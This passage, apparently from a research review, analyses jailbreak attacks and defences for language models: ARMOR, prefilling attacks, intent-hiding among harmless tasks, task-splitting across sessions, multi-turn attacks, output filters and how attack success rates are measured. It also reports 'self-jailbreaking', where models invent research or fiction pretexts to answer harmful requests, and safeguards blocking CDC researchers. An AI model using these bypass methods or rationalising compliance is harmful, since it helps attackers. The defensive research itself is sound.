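Other models gained less from the same material, which suggests that a list of disguises is of limited use to a model that has not learned how to use it. Adding the list and policy to the models' instructions reduced compliance on WildJailbreak from 26.3% to 25.0% for o1, from 42.5% to 34.1% for o3-mini, and from 78.4% to 43.4% for the original Qwen model.

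### Disguises missing from the list

None of the results in that table show how ARMOR handles unfamiliar disguises. Its training data included disguised prompts from WildJailbreak and from a collection made with PAIR, and it was tested on different prompts from the same sources. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, models trained on WildJailbreak's disguised requests also reached very low attack success rates on prompts from the same generator, without any special reasoning.

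Zhao and colleagues tested unfamiliar disguises in two other experiments. The first used four published attacks missing from ARMOR's list. The table gives the ASR in per cent with no list, with the original list, and with a list updated to include the four attacks.

| Attack | No list | Original list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack (reversed words or letters) | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| DarkCite (invented citations) | 7.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
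| Implicit Reference (harmful aim left implicit) | 13.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| CodeAttack (request recast as code) | 20.1 | 0 | 0 |

The original list had already brought every rate down to 1% or less, so updating it could lower any rate by at most one percentage point. The fall to zero that the abstract highlights is therefore weak evidence that ARMOR can adapt quickly to an attack that defeats it. The comparison between no list and the original list is more interesting, because the original list cut CodeAttack's success rate from 20.1% to zero without naming that attack.

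The four attacks may have been less unfamiliar than they seem, because the original list already had entries for appeals to authoritative sources and for format-based disguises, which overlap with invented citations and code. Even so, a defence that only has to recognise the general kind of disguise would be much more useful than one that needs an entry for every variant.

In the second experiment, the team removed all training examples labelled with any of three disguises, about a fifth of all disguised examples, and retrained the model. The next table gives the success rates in per cent for prompts that used the removed disguises.

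| Disguise | Qwen2.5 | STAR-1 | STAIR | ARMOR trained on it | ARMOR not trained on it | Same, with the disguise added to its list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded language | 38 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Role-based | 29 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Format-based | 44 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

This is better evidence of generalisation, because the retrained model had seen far fewer examples of these disguises but did better than STAR-1 and STAIR. It may still have seen some, because each training prompt had only one label and real jailbreak prompts usually combine several tactics. A prompt labelled with another disguise could therefore also have contained one of these three. Updating the list improved results on all three disguises by one to four points, but the test used prompts written in advance, so attackers could not adapt to the new entry.

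### How hard the attacks tried

AutoDAN-Turbo and Adversarial Reasoning both searched against ARMOR itself and adapted to its behaviour, with up to 150 rounds per request for AutoDAN-Turbo and 24 for Adversarial Reasoning. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of ARMOR's robustness than a test with prompts borrowed from another model. Ordinary training on WildJailbreak did little to stop PAIR in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, so ARMOR's low attack success rates under adaptive attack probably reflect more than its training data.

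None of the attacks was tailored to ARMOR's three steps, for example by searching for prompts whose intent the model would misstate. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by tailoring attacks to each one, but they did not test ARMOR, so its resistance to such attacks is unknown.

Adversarial Reasoning may also have worked badly against ARMOR for a technical reason. The attack's graded signal measures how likely the target is to begin its response by complying, but ARMOR begins with an analysis of the disguise. The paper does not describe whether or how the team adjusted the signal for this. If the signal stopped tracking success, the search would have had little to guide it. The same concern applies to the other reasoning models, but they were jailbroken much more often.

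The attackers were fairly weak models too. Qwen2.5-7B wrote and scored the prompts for AutoDAN-Turbo, and Mixtral-8x7B wrote them for Adversarial Reasoning. Sabbaghi and colleagues had found that Adversarial Reasoning succeeded more often with a stronger attacker.

In these tests, the attackers could see only ARMOR's final answer. Its reasoning and system prompt were hidden, as they would be in many commercial services. ARMOR's reasoning includes the disguise it has detected and the intent it has recovered, so a search program with access to it would have information about why each attempt failed, instead of only a refusal. Anyone who ran the model on their own computer would have that access.

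Visible reasoning can also be harmful. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, longer reasoning reduced the models' robustness on SORRY-Bench by 20% to 40%. They explain this with the same arithmetic as repeated jailbreak attempts, but count tokens instead of attempts. If every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Real risks vary greatly from token to token, and one harmful token is seldom useful to an attacker, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

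Making ARMOR safer also made it somewhat less helpful. It complied with 86.0% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 96.8% for the original Qwen model, so refusals rose from about 8 to 35. ARMOR still complied more often than STAIR after DPO (71.6%) and STAR-1 (68.0%), but less often than o1 (90.0%). Some of the refusals may be due to the policy, which forbids specialised medical, legal and financial advice. ARMOR's accuracy also fell by three percentage points on each of two sets of mathematics problems.

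Three of ARMOR's six authors, Somesh Jha, Patrick McDaniel and Chaowei Xiao, also worked on AutoDAN-Turbo. They know how to run that attack properly, but they also designed the defence with it in mind. All the results above come from its developers, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tested ARMOR under attack.

### Safety reasoning learned from plain requests

ARMOR trained on thousands of disguised prompts. SRG had suggested that a model could learn much of the same resistance from plain prompts if it learned to reason about them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tests that idea further while studying a different failure.

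Yong and Bach found that training a model to reason about mathematics or code can undo its refusals. The original chat models complied with less than 5% of StrongREJECT's plain harmful requests, while the reasoning models built from them complied with 60% to 95%. In many of these cases, the reasoning justified answering by assuming, with no prompting from the user, that the request was for research or fiction. They call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, but the model still answered.

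To repair the damage, Yong and Bach mixed just 50 examples from the STAR-1 dataset into the reasoning training. Each pairs a plain harmful request with reasoning that recalls and applies a policy. The table gives the ASR in per cent for two models, each trained with and without these examples. The first four rows use StrongREJECT's requests. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

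| Test | Qwen-based, without | Qwen-based, with | Llama-based, without | Llama-based, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive template attack | 85.4 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 16.7 |
| Past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Prefilling | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

Training on fifty plain examples made the models much more resistant to attacks that the safety data did not contain. But part of this gain was recovery of resistance that mathematics training had removed. The table does not include the original chat models, so it is not clear whether safety reasoning made the models better at resisting disguised requests than they were originally.

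Protection was weakest on WildJailbreak, where results were seven points worse than on the past-tense attack for the Llama-based model, but only three points worse for the Qwen-based model. A model trained on the whole STAR-1 dataset did little better, at 21.4%. As in the refusal training experiments, more plain examples helped little after the first few. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning training also needs adversarial prompts. RECAP, the best method in their comparison, scored 11.3%.

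The training made the repaired Qwen-based model less likely to act on its own justifications for answering, but the reasoning in about 37% of its safe responses still contained an attempt at one.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, also found that old behaviour persisted after models learned new reasoning. They used larger reasoning models to teach safety reasoning to six small chat models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. An attacker who can ask repeatedly would benefit from this inconsistency.

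Unsafe answers also resembled the behaviour of the model before safety training. If *h*_new and *h*_old are the internal states of the trained and original models at the last token of an answer, their cosine similarity is

(*h*_new · *h*_old) / (‖*h*_new‖ ‖*h*_old‖)

and it tended to be higher for unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang used this as a filter, keeping whichever of the eight answers had the lowest similarity. On average, this reduced the ASR by 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 28.2% on DAN prompts, while picking an answer at random made almost no difference. The filter still worked after further training with reinforcement learning. It reduced performance on two tests of general ability by 7.6% and 11.4%, which is more than the "minimal loss" in the abstract suggests.

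They conclude that unsafe answers come from the original model. But an answer with careful safety reasoning may just look less like what the original model would write, so the measure may partly detect style. The same classifier, Llama-Guard-3, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the answers, so anything it consistently misses would affect all three.

### Training on trick questions

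In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang and colleagues tried to teach models to look beneath the surface of a request without using harmful requests. Asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, a model that associates short distances with walking may recommend walking, even though the car has to be there too. The team calls such questions "cunning data" and collected 72,000 of them from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd puzzles.

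As the model wrote its own answer to each question, it learned to match the predictions of a copy of itself. The copy had notes on the trick in the question, which the model did not see. Some of the models then received the team's safety training on plain requests, described earlier. The table gives the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that received an unsafe or controversial answer.

| Model | Original | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Both |
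|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83 | 72 | 83 | 73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82 | 64 | 74 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 47 | 65 | 41 |

On all three models, training on trick questions alone protected against these disguises better than safety training on plain requests did. This is striking because only about 1% of the trick questions touched on safety, though the team did not test what happens without them. It also trained each version only once. There was no comparison with ordinary questions taught by the same method, so the method may explain some of the improvement.

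Even with both kinds of training, at least 41% of the disguised prompts succeeded. ARMOR's ASR on WildJailbreak was 0.3%, but ARMOR had trained on that dataset, whereas these models had seen no jailbreaks in either stage. The two evaluations also used different judges. Over-refusal on XSTest was between 8% and 9% with both kinds of training, up to two points higher than with safety training alone. Adding trick questions helped less with SInternal, a stronger safety method that trains a model to verify answers. Across three tests and three models, the average ASR fell from 17.4% to 15.1%, and on WildJailbreak it rose slightly for Qwen3-8B.

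Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical account of when the habit should transfer. In a simplified linear model, let *D* be the average distance that a disguise moves a request's internal representation. Then

*D* ≤ ρ × [(cos α / κ) × √(*E* / μ) + *L* sin α]

- ρ is the size of the change that the disguise makes to the surface of the request.
- α measures how far that change lies outside the kinds of surface variation in the trick questions. It is 0° if they cover the change completely and 90° if they do not cover it at all.
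- *E* is the model's error in recovering the meaning of the trick questions.
- κ and μ are larger when the trick questions vary more, in surface and in meaning respectively.
- *L* is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that the questions did not cover.

If α is 0°, the second term disappears and learning to solve trick questions lowers the limit on *D*. If α is 90°, only ρ*L* remains, and getting better at trick questions does not guarantee a lower *D*. Even this indirect training therefore depends on coverage. The team did not measure α or the other quantities, so the formula does not predict which disguises will fail.

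Their analysis of the models' written reasoning is more relevant to ARMOR. A judge that did not know which model it was reading checked whether the reasoning correctly identified the requested action and target, and whether a safety rule governed the reasoning before the model started planning a harmful answer. Adding trick questions before safety training changed the rate of correct identification by less than two percentage points on every model, but raised the rate at which a safety rule governed the reasoning in time by 14 to 16 points.

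The trick questions were meant to teach models to find the hidden task, but the improvement came almost entirely from models acting on a safety rule once they had found the task. This fits the self-jailbreaking results, where models had usually noticed the harm, better than ARMOR's diagnosis that models fail because they misread the intent. Both findings can be right, because AutoDAN-Turbo and Adversarial Reasoning keep revising a prompt until it works and may produce disguises that are harder to read than those in a fixed test. ARMOR trains a model both to state the intent and to check it against a policy, and its ablations do not show how much each contributed to its success under those two attacks.

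## Models of 2026: disguised requests and the protections around them

Researchers tested ARMOR, SRG and HARC mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models most people use are far larger, and many run behind separate filters that check the conversation. Nearly all of these models refuse undisguised harmful requests, so testing with such requests no longer shows much about which models are safe.

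### Literary and scholarly rewrites

Galisai and colleagues sent each rewritten request in their benchmark to the models' public interfaces as a single message, and did not adjust it after a refusal. DeepSeek-V3.2 had rewritten the requests without any information about the target models. The success rate of about 55% therefore comes from a fixed attack that was not tailored to any particular model.

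The results behind that average vary very widely. The table shows the ASR in per cent on rewritten requests for eight of the 31 models, for all subjects and for two individual subjects.

| Model | All subjects | Indiscriminate weapons | Election advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41.1 | 26.7 | 54.8 |
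| gpt-oss-120b | 55.6 | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2 | 61.4 | 92.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.0 | 88.9 | 95.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered fewer than 2% of the plain requests unsafely, compared with an average of about 3% for Anthropic's three models. On rewritten requests, the unsafe rates rose to 74.1% for Kimi and 16.7% for Anthropic's models.

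OpenAI's average of about 42% combines two different groups. The closed models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini failed on 30.2% and 22.5% of rewritten requests, while the open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, failed on 55.6% and 59.5%. Google's models do not show the same split. The open-weight Gemma 4 failed on 68.4%, slightly less often than the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude Sonnet and Opus failed on none of the weapons requests, but the percentages in that column suggest that each model received only about 45. A model that failed on 6% of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of no failures in 45. The zeros could come from a filter for chemical and biological weapons on the public interface, or from safety training that concentrated on weapons.

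The absolute rates depend a good deal on the scoring. The three judge models received only the answer, so they could not check whether it fulfilled the original request, and they were instructed to mark doubtful answers unsafe. All three were also among the models tested. Election advice had the highest rate of any subject, at 69%, and much of what the benchmark counts as unsafe is less dangerous than help with a weapon. The "cyber offence" category consists of requests about intellectual property and privacy, so its 56% rate is poor evidence about hacking.

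These problems matter less when comparing models, since the same judges scored every model. The lack of harmless requests in the same styles is a bigger problem, because without them the benchmark does not measure over-refusal.

### A request hidden among harmless tasks

An attacker can leave a request fairly recognisable and surround it with other tasks, rather than change its style as Galisai and colleagues did. Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, studied messages that combine one harmful request with up to five harmless language tasks, and asked what it would mean for such a message to conceal its purpose perfectly.

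They start with a collection of *n* tasks. Each task *i* has a probability ε*ᵢ* that some checker, such as a safety classifier, would judge it harmful. If one task is picked at random, the probability of harmful intent is the average over the collection:

ρ = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₙ*) / *n*

The checker receives a message that combines *k* of the tasks. It treats each task as equally likely to be the one the sender wants, so its new estimate of harmful intent, *r*, is the average of ε over those *k* tasks. Tian and Tandon define concealment as perfect when *r* = ρ, meaning that reading the message leaves the checker's estimate unchanged.

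Suppose one in ten of the library's tasks is a request for an ending. A checker gives each of these a 0.98 chance of being forbidden and every other task a 0.01 chance, so the average is 0.107. A reader who asks only for the ending gets a score of 0.98. If she adds nine harmless tasks, her message scores (0.98 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.107. This matches the library's average, so the score perfectly conceals her purpose even though she is still asking who the murderer is.

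The definition suits a checker that has to guess which single task matters. But the library assistant has to carry out all ten, and a checker that examined them one at a time would still find the task with a score of 0.98. Perfect concealment in this sense therefore comes from the averaging, and the harm may still be easy to find.

Concealment also has a price. The attacker wants the model to carry out the target task *t*, so the message *q* has to keep that task identifiable. Tian and Tandon measure this by

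ℓ = log(P(*t* | *q*) / P(*t*))

which compares how likely a reader of the message would be to pick out the target with how likely they would be to guess it beforehand. Suppose the library's collection has 100 tasks. If the message contains only the request for the ending, the ratio is 100. With ten equally prominent tasks, it is 10. A message that contained all 100 would match the average exactly, but the ratio would be 1 and ℓ would be zero, because the message would give no sign of what the reader cared about. An attacker therefore wants the smallest set of tasks that conceals the request well enough.

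Finding a small set that matches the average exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. This does little to help defenders, because a real filter usually blocks messages above some threshold, and Tian and Tandon prove that the smallest set that gets below a threshold is easy to find.

The test used 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench dataset. For each request, Qwen3-32B wrote 20 combined messages at each size, from two tasks to six. The targets were small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results do not describe the leading models of 2026. HarmBench's classifier judged success, and a second model graded from 0 to 1 how fully each answer carried out the original request. The table shows three of the targets.

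| Target model | ASR, plain request (%) | ASR, any message up to six tasks (%) | Faithfulness, plain | Faithfulness, two tasks | Faithfulness, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 96 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0 | 73 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 60 | 99 | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.061 |

The two Qwen models could be made to answer most of the requests they had refused. They have the same number of parameters but different post-training, and post-training made more difference than size did. Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all ended between 96% and 99%.

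The comparison favours the combined messages, because the plain request had one attempt and the combined versions had up to 100. On Qwen3-4B, the ASR rose from 3% to 86% once the search included 20 two-task messages per request. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 9% per message would be enough to reach 86%. Tian and Tandon did not test a control in which Qwen3-32B reworded the request 20 times without adding a task, so part of the rise may come from rewording and repetition.

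The theory describes one way to hide a request, but these models complied long before the request was fully hidden. By the paper's estimates, a typical request needed about nine harmless tasks to reach the chosen average of 0.103. A single task lowered the score only to about 0.5, but it produced most of the gain on Qwen3-4B.

The faithfulness scores fell as tasks were added on four of the six models in that part of the study. The other two, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Gemma-3-4B-IT, showed no consistent trend. The scores probably fell partly because answers were limited to 512 tokens, so each extra task left less room for the one the attacker wanted. The combined message may also have softened the request, turning a demand for instructions into a general discussion.

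Tian and Tandon caution that the scores average over all answers, including refusals, so the fall does not prove that successful answers became less faithful. The grader was also imprecise. It gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a score of 0.098 on plain requests, even though none of the model's answers counted as a success and a refusal should have scored zero. Differences of two or three hundredths may therefore mean little. The fall on Mistral, from 0.233 to 0.061, is too large to dismiss as grader error. It agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the disguises that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers.

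### When the attacker starts the answer

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, tests the safeguards of new models. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's newest open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers wrote the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

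The 99.4% result shows that Kimi's refusals depended almost entirely on the model generating the first words of its answer itself, which is the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described. The result is not evidence that Kimi fails to recognise disguised requests, because prefilling an answer leaves the harmful request in plain view.

FAR.AI had tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request, but three attacks each succeeded at least 99% of the time overall. One attack prefilled the model's answer and took about two and a half hours to develop. Another invented a user with special authorisation and took 45 minutes to develop.

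The third attack took the testers 15 minutes because they used one that someone had already written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model, for 100% of requests.

Mismatched generalisation is a weak excuse for this failure because the DeepSeek jailbreak, unlike the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, was already public. A developer who collected known jailbreaks could have included it in the safety training. Struppek and colleagues infer that any updates to the safeguards did not address this jailbreak.

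The jailbroken DeepSeek model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Hiding a request among other tasks may make the answer worse, but these attacks did not. They left the request easy to read and gave the model either a reason to answer it or the start of an answer.

### Filters outside the model

If training leaves gaps that an attacker can find in fifteen minutes, a developer can add a second check that does not depend on the model's willingness to refuse. An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads the answer. The chance that harmful content reaches the user is then

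P(model complies) × P(filter misses the answer | model complies)

If a disguise gets past the model 55% of the time and the filter misses 5% of the resulting answers, about 2.8% of attempts get through both. The filter's miss rate has to be measured on answers to disguised requests, because a disguise that gets past the model may also make the answer harder for the filter to detect. For example, an attacker might ask for the answer in code or in metaphor.

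An output classifier can catch a disguised request without recognising the disguise, because it checks the reply. However the library reader words her question, a reply that answers it must contain the murderer's name, and a program can search for that name. The filter around Cygnet suggests how much a check outside the model can do.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of the early evidence that classifiers can protect a model from jailbreaks. The team listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples in many styles and languages, and trained an input and an output classifier on them. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals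 in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to answer rose by 23.7%.

Outside testers also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. That version was easier to defend because it refused far too many harmless questions. Like refusal training, the classifiers depend on how well their training examples cover possible attacks. But a developer can retrain a classifier on a new attack without retraining the model it protects.

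### Closed models with several layers

Closed models run only on servers belonging to their developer or its partners, so every message can pass through such filters. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four of these models. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, used a program to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find one.

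Developing an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and developing one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

The dollar figures apply to one set of tools, used by an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. A method that worked on half the requests in a field would fall below the threshold and not be counted, though it would still be useful to an attacker.

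FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which can include refusal training, filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. The comparison does not measure what each layer contributed. Its ranking resembles the one from the literary rewrites, where Claude models also did best and Gemini and Grok models were among the worst, although the two tests used different model versions. FAR.AI has also worked for OpenAI, one of the companies it ranked, helping to test and improve GPT-5's safeguards in 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

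In a conversation, an attacker gets several chances and can respond to refusals, so some increase in success over single prompts is to be expected. At Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models with both kinds of attack and found that the two tests ranked the models differently. They used 15 models, roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Across the models, the attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations, as the news site DIGIT reports. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% for single prompts to 24.68% for conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.10% to 73.35%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*.

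That report dates from May 2026. In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account of Cisco researchers who got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The 88% in the headline matches the highest rate in the May report, which covered attacks in general, so it is probably not a success rate for biological weapons. The July result does not contradict FAR.AI's, because getting some information once is much easier than finding a method that works on three-quarters of all requests. Information about biological weapons can also be anything from history to a protocol.

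Splitting a task between conversations makes it even harder to catch, because a filter that checks one conversation at a time has only part of the task to examine. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on criminals' prompt logs read by Cisco's security group Talos. The criminals got past safeguards by dividing the work between sessions and by claiming to own the systems they were attacking. A developer can respond by monitoring accounts instead of messages. Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

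These protections also obstruct legitimate work. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A public health officer and an attacker can ask the same question about how a virus spreads, and a filter that reads only the text cannot tell them apart.

### Why open weights lose this protection

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, explains that users can reach a closed model only through its developer's interface. Filters and account bans depend on this restriction. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without any filter, write the opening of every answer and make unlimited attempts unobserved. They can also use an "abliterated" version, whose refusals someone has already removed.

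A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can still put filters around it. FAR.AI ran all its attacks on V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface, so any filters DeepSeek had in place did not stop them. Filters on DeepSeek's servers also don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere. Struppek and colleagues add that a developer cannot patch copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on them will keep working.

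The remaining option is to change the weights before release. Developers can improve refusal training, which has the limits described in earlier sections, or make the model less able to help with harmful requests. According to the US standards agency NIST, American and British government evaluators found that the safeguards of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. The model was well behind the most capable American models at such work, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with their 28.5.

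AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot then reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. This protection does not depend on the model detecting a user's intent. FAR.AI got the same model to comply with nearly every request, including those about cyber attacks, by prefilling its answers, but how much a compliant answer helps an attacker depends on what the model can still do.

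## When attack success rates can be compared

The AutoDAN-Turbo paper reports that the attack PAIR succeeded on 16.6% of requests against Llama-3-8B, while the Adversarial Reasoning paper reports 66% against the same model. Both figures could be right, because two tests of the same attack on the same model can still differ in many other ways.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. Three things determine the quantity it estimates: the distribution *D* of harmful requests that matter, the criterion *s* for counting an answer as harmful, and the conditions *C* of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries are allowed. In practice, researchers use a finite list of requests in place of *D* and a judge in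 place of *s*.

Comparing two ASRs can show which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if the quantities they measure are worth comparing and each ASR measures its own quantity well. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, however many patients are enrolled. A study fails the second if its requests poorly represent *D* or its judge poorly approximates *s*.

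Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a model on the test questions between runs, the second run no longer measures the same thing. The procedures also don't have to be identical for a comparison to be fair, since a test in French needs different requests from a test in English.

The argument applies only to comparisons of success rates. A single success is enough to prove that a weakness exists. FAR.AI, for example, did not need to compare rates to show that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's new model.

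### Asking once and asking 49 times

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. For each request, they sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one answer per request. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time.

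Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They drew 49 answers to each of the same 100 MaliciousInstruct requests at every setting, and added two higher temperatures, which make a model choose improbable tokens more often. On Llama 2 13B, the attack success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose steadily with temperature.

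If *p* is the chance that one answer to a given request is harmful, the single-answer success rate is the average of *p* over the requests. The 49-answer rate, which counts an attack as successful if any of the 49 answers is harmful, is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^49. Two settings can have the same single-answer rate and very different 49-answer rates. Suppose that at one setting 20 of 100 requests always get a harmful answer and the other 80 never do, while at another setting every request gets one 20% of the time. The single-answer rate is 20% at both settings, but the 49-answer rate is 20% at the first and almost 100% at the second.

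The real change was less extreme. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. With 49 tries, a request with a 5% chance per try succeeds at least once about 92% of the time. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate for a single answer also rose with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect on that model.

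The single-answer rate measures how often a user who asks once will get a harmful answer. The other rate measures how often a persistent attacker will succeed, provided the attacker can tell which of 49 answers is the harmful one. Identifying that answer was a minor obstacle in this experiment, because letting the scoring model choose lowered the ASR only modestly.

Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each method about 50 tries per request but giving the plain request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests from that study to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of them got at least one answer that the judge classified as harmful. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and many of the others were below 60%.

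The 83% is probably too high, though. The two studies used different judges, and a judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of 50 safe answers about 40% of the time. The judge here came from Huang and colleagues, who found that it had passed answers made up only of filler tokens and had to remove those answers. Text sampled at very high temperatures is often incoherent, so the judge may well have made similar errors here.

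### When the requests or the judge are wrong

Some of the 160 requests were also not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. They judged seven to be borderline and two plainly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had cited an ASR above 80% in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke the policy.

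Comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) between subjects have a related problem, because nobody has checked that the requests in each subject are equally hard to refuse. Election advice may have had the highest ASR in the benchmark of literary rewrites because its requests were harder to refuse.

The effect of judge error is easy to calculate for a single try. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly calls harmful, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The expected ASR is then

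ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASR is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. By the formula, the judge must have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The ASRs differ because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first model and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

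Judges behave differently from model to model. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one test of a single attack, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Without human labels, nobody can tell from these figures which model was safer.

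Judges can also favour some attacks over others. Attacks that use meaningless strings may confuse the target into making up irrelevant material, which some judges count as harmful. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases found no successes for the persuasion attack PAP on any model, while a different judge found success rates of up to 43% on GPT models.

If researchers label a sample of answers by hand, they can estimate TPR and FPR and rearrange the formula:

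α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives 50% for both models. Very low rates need particular care because if a judge wrongly counts 4% of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still have an expected ASR of 4%.

### Why PAIR has several success rates

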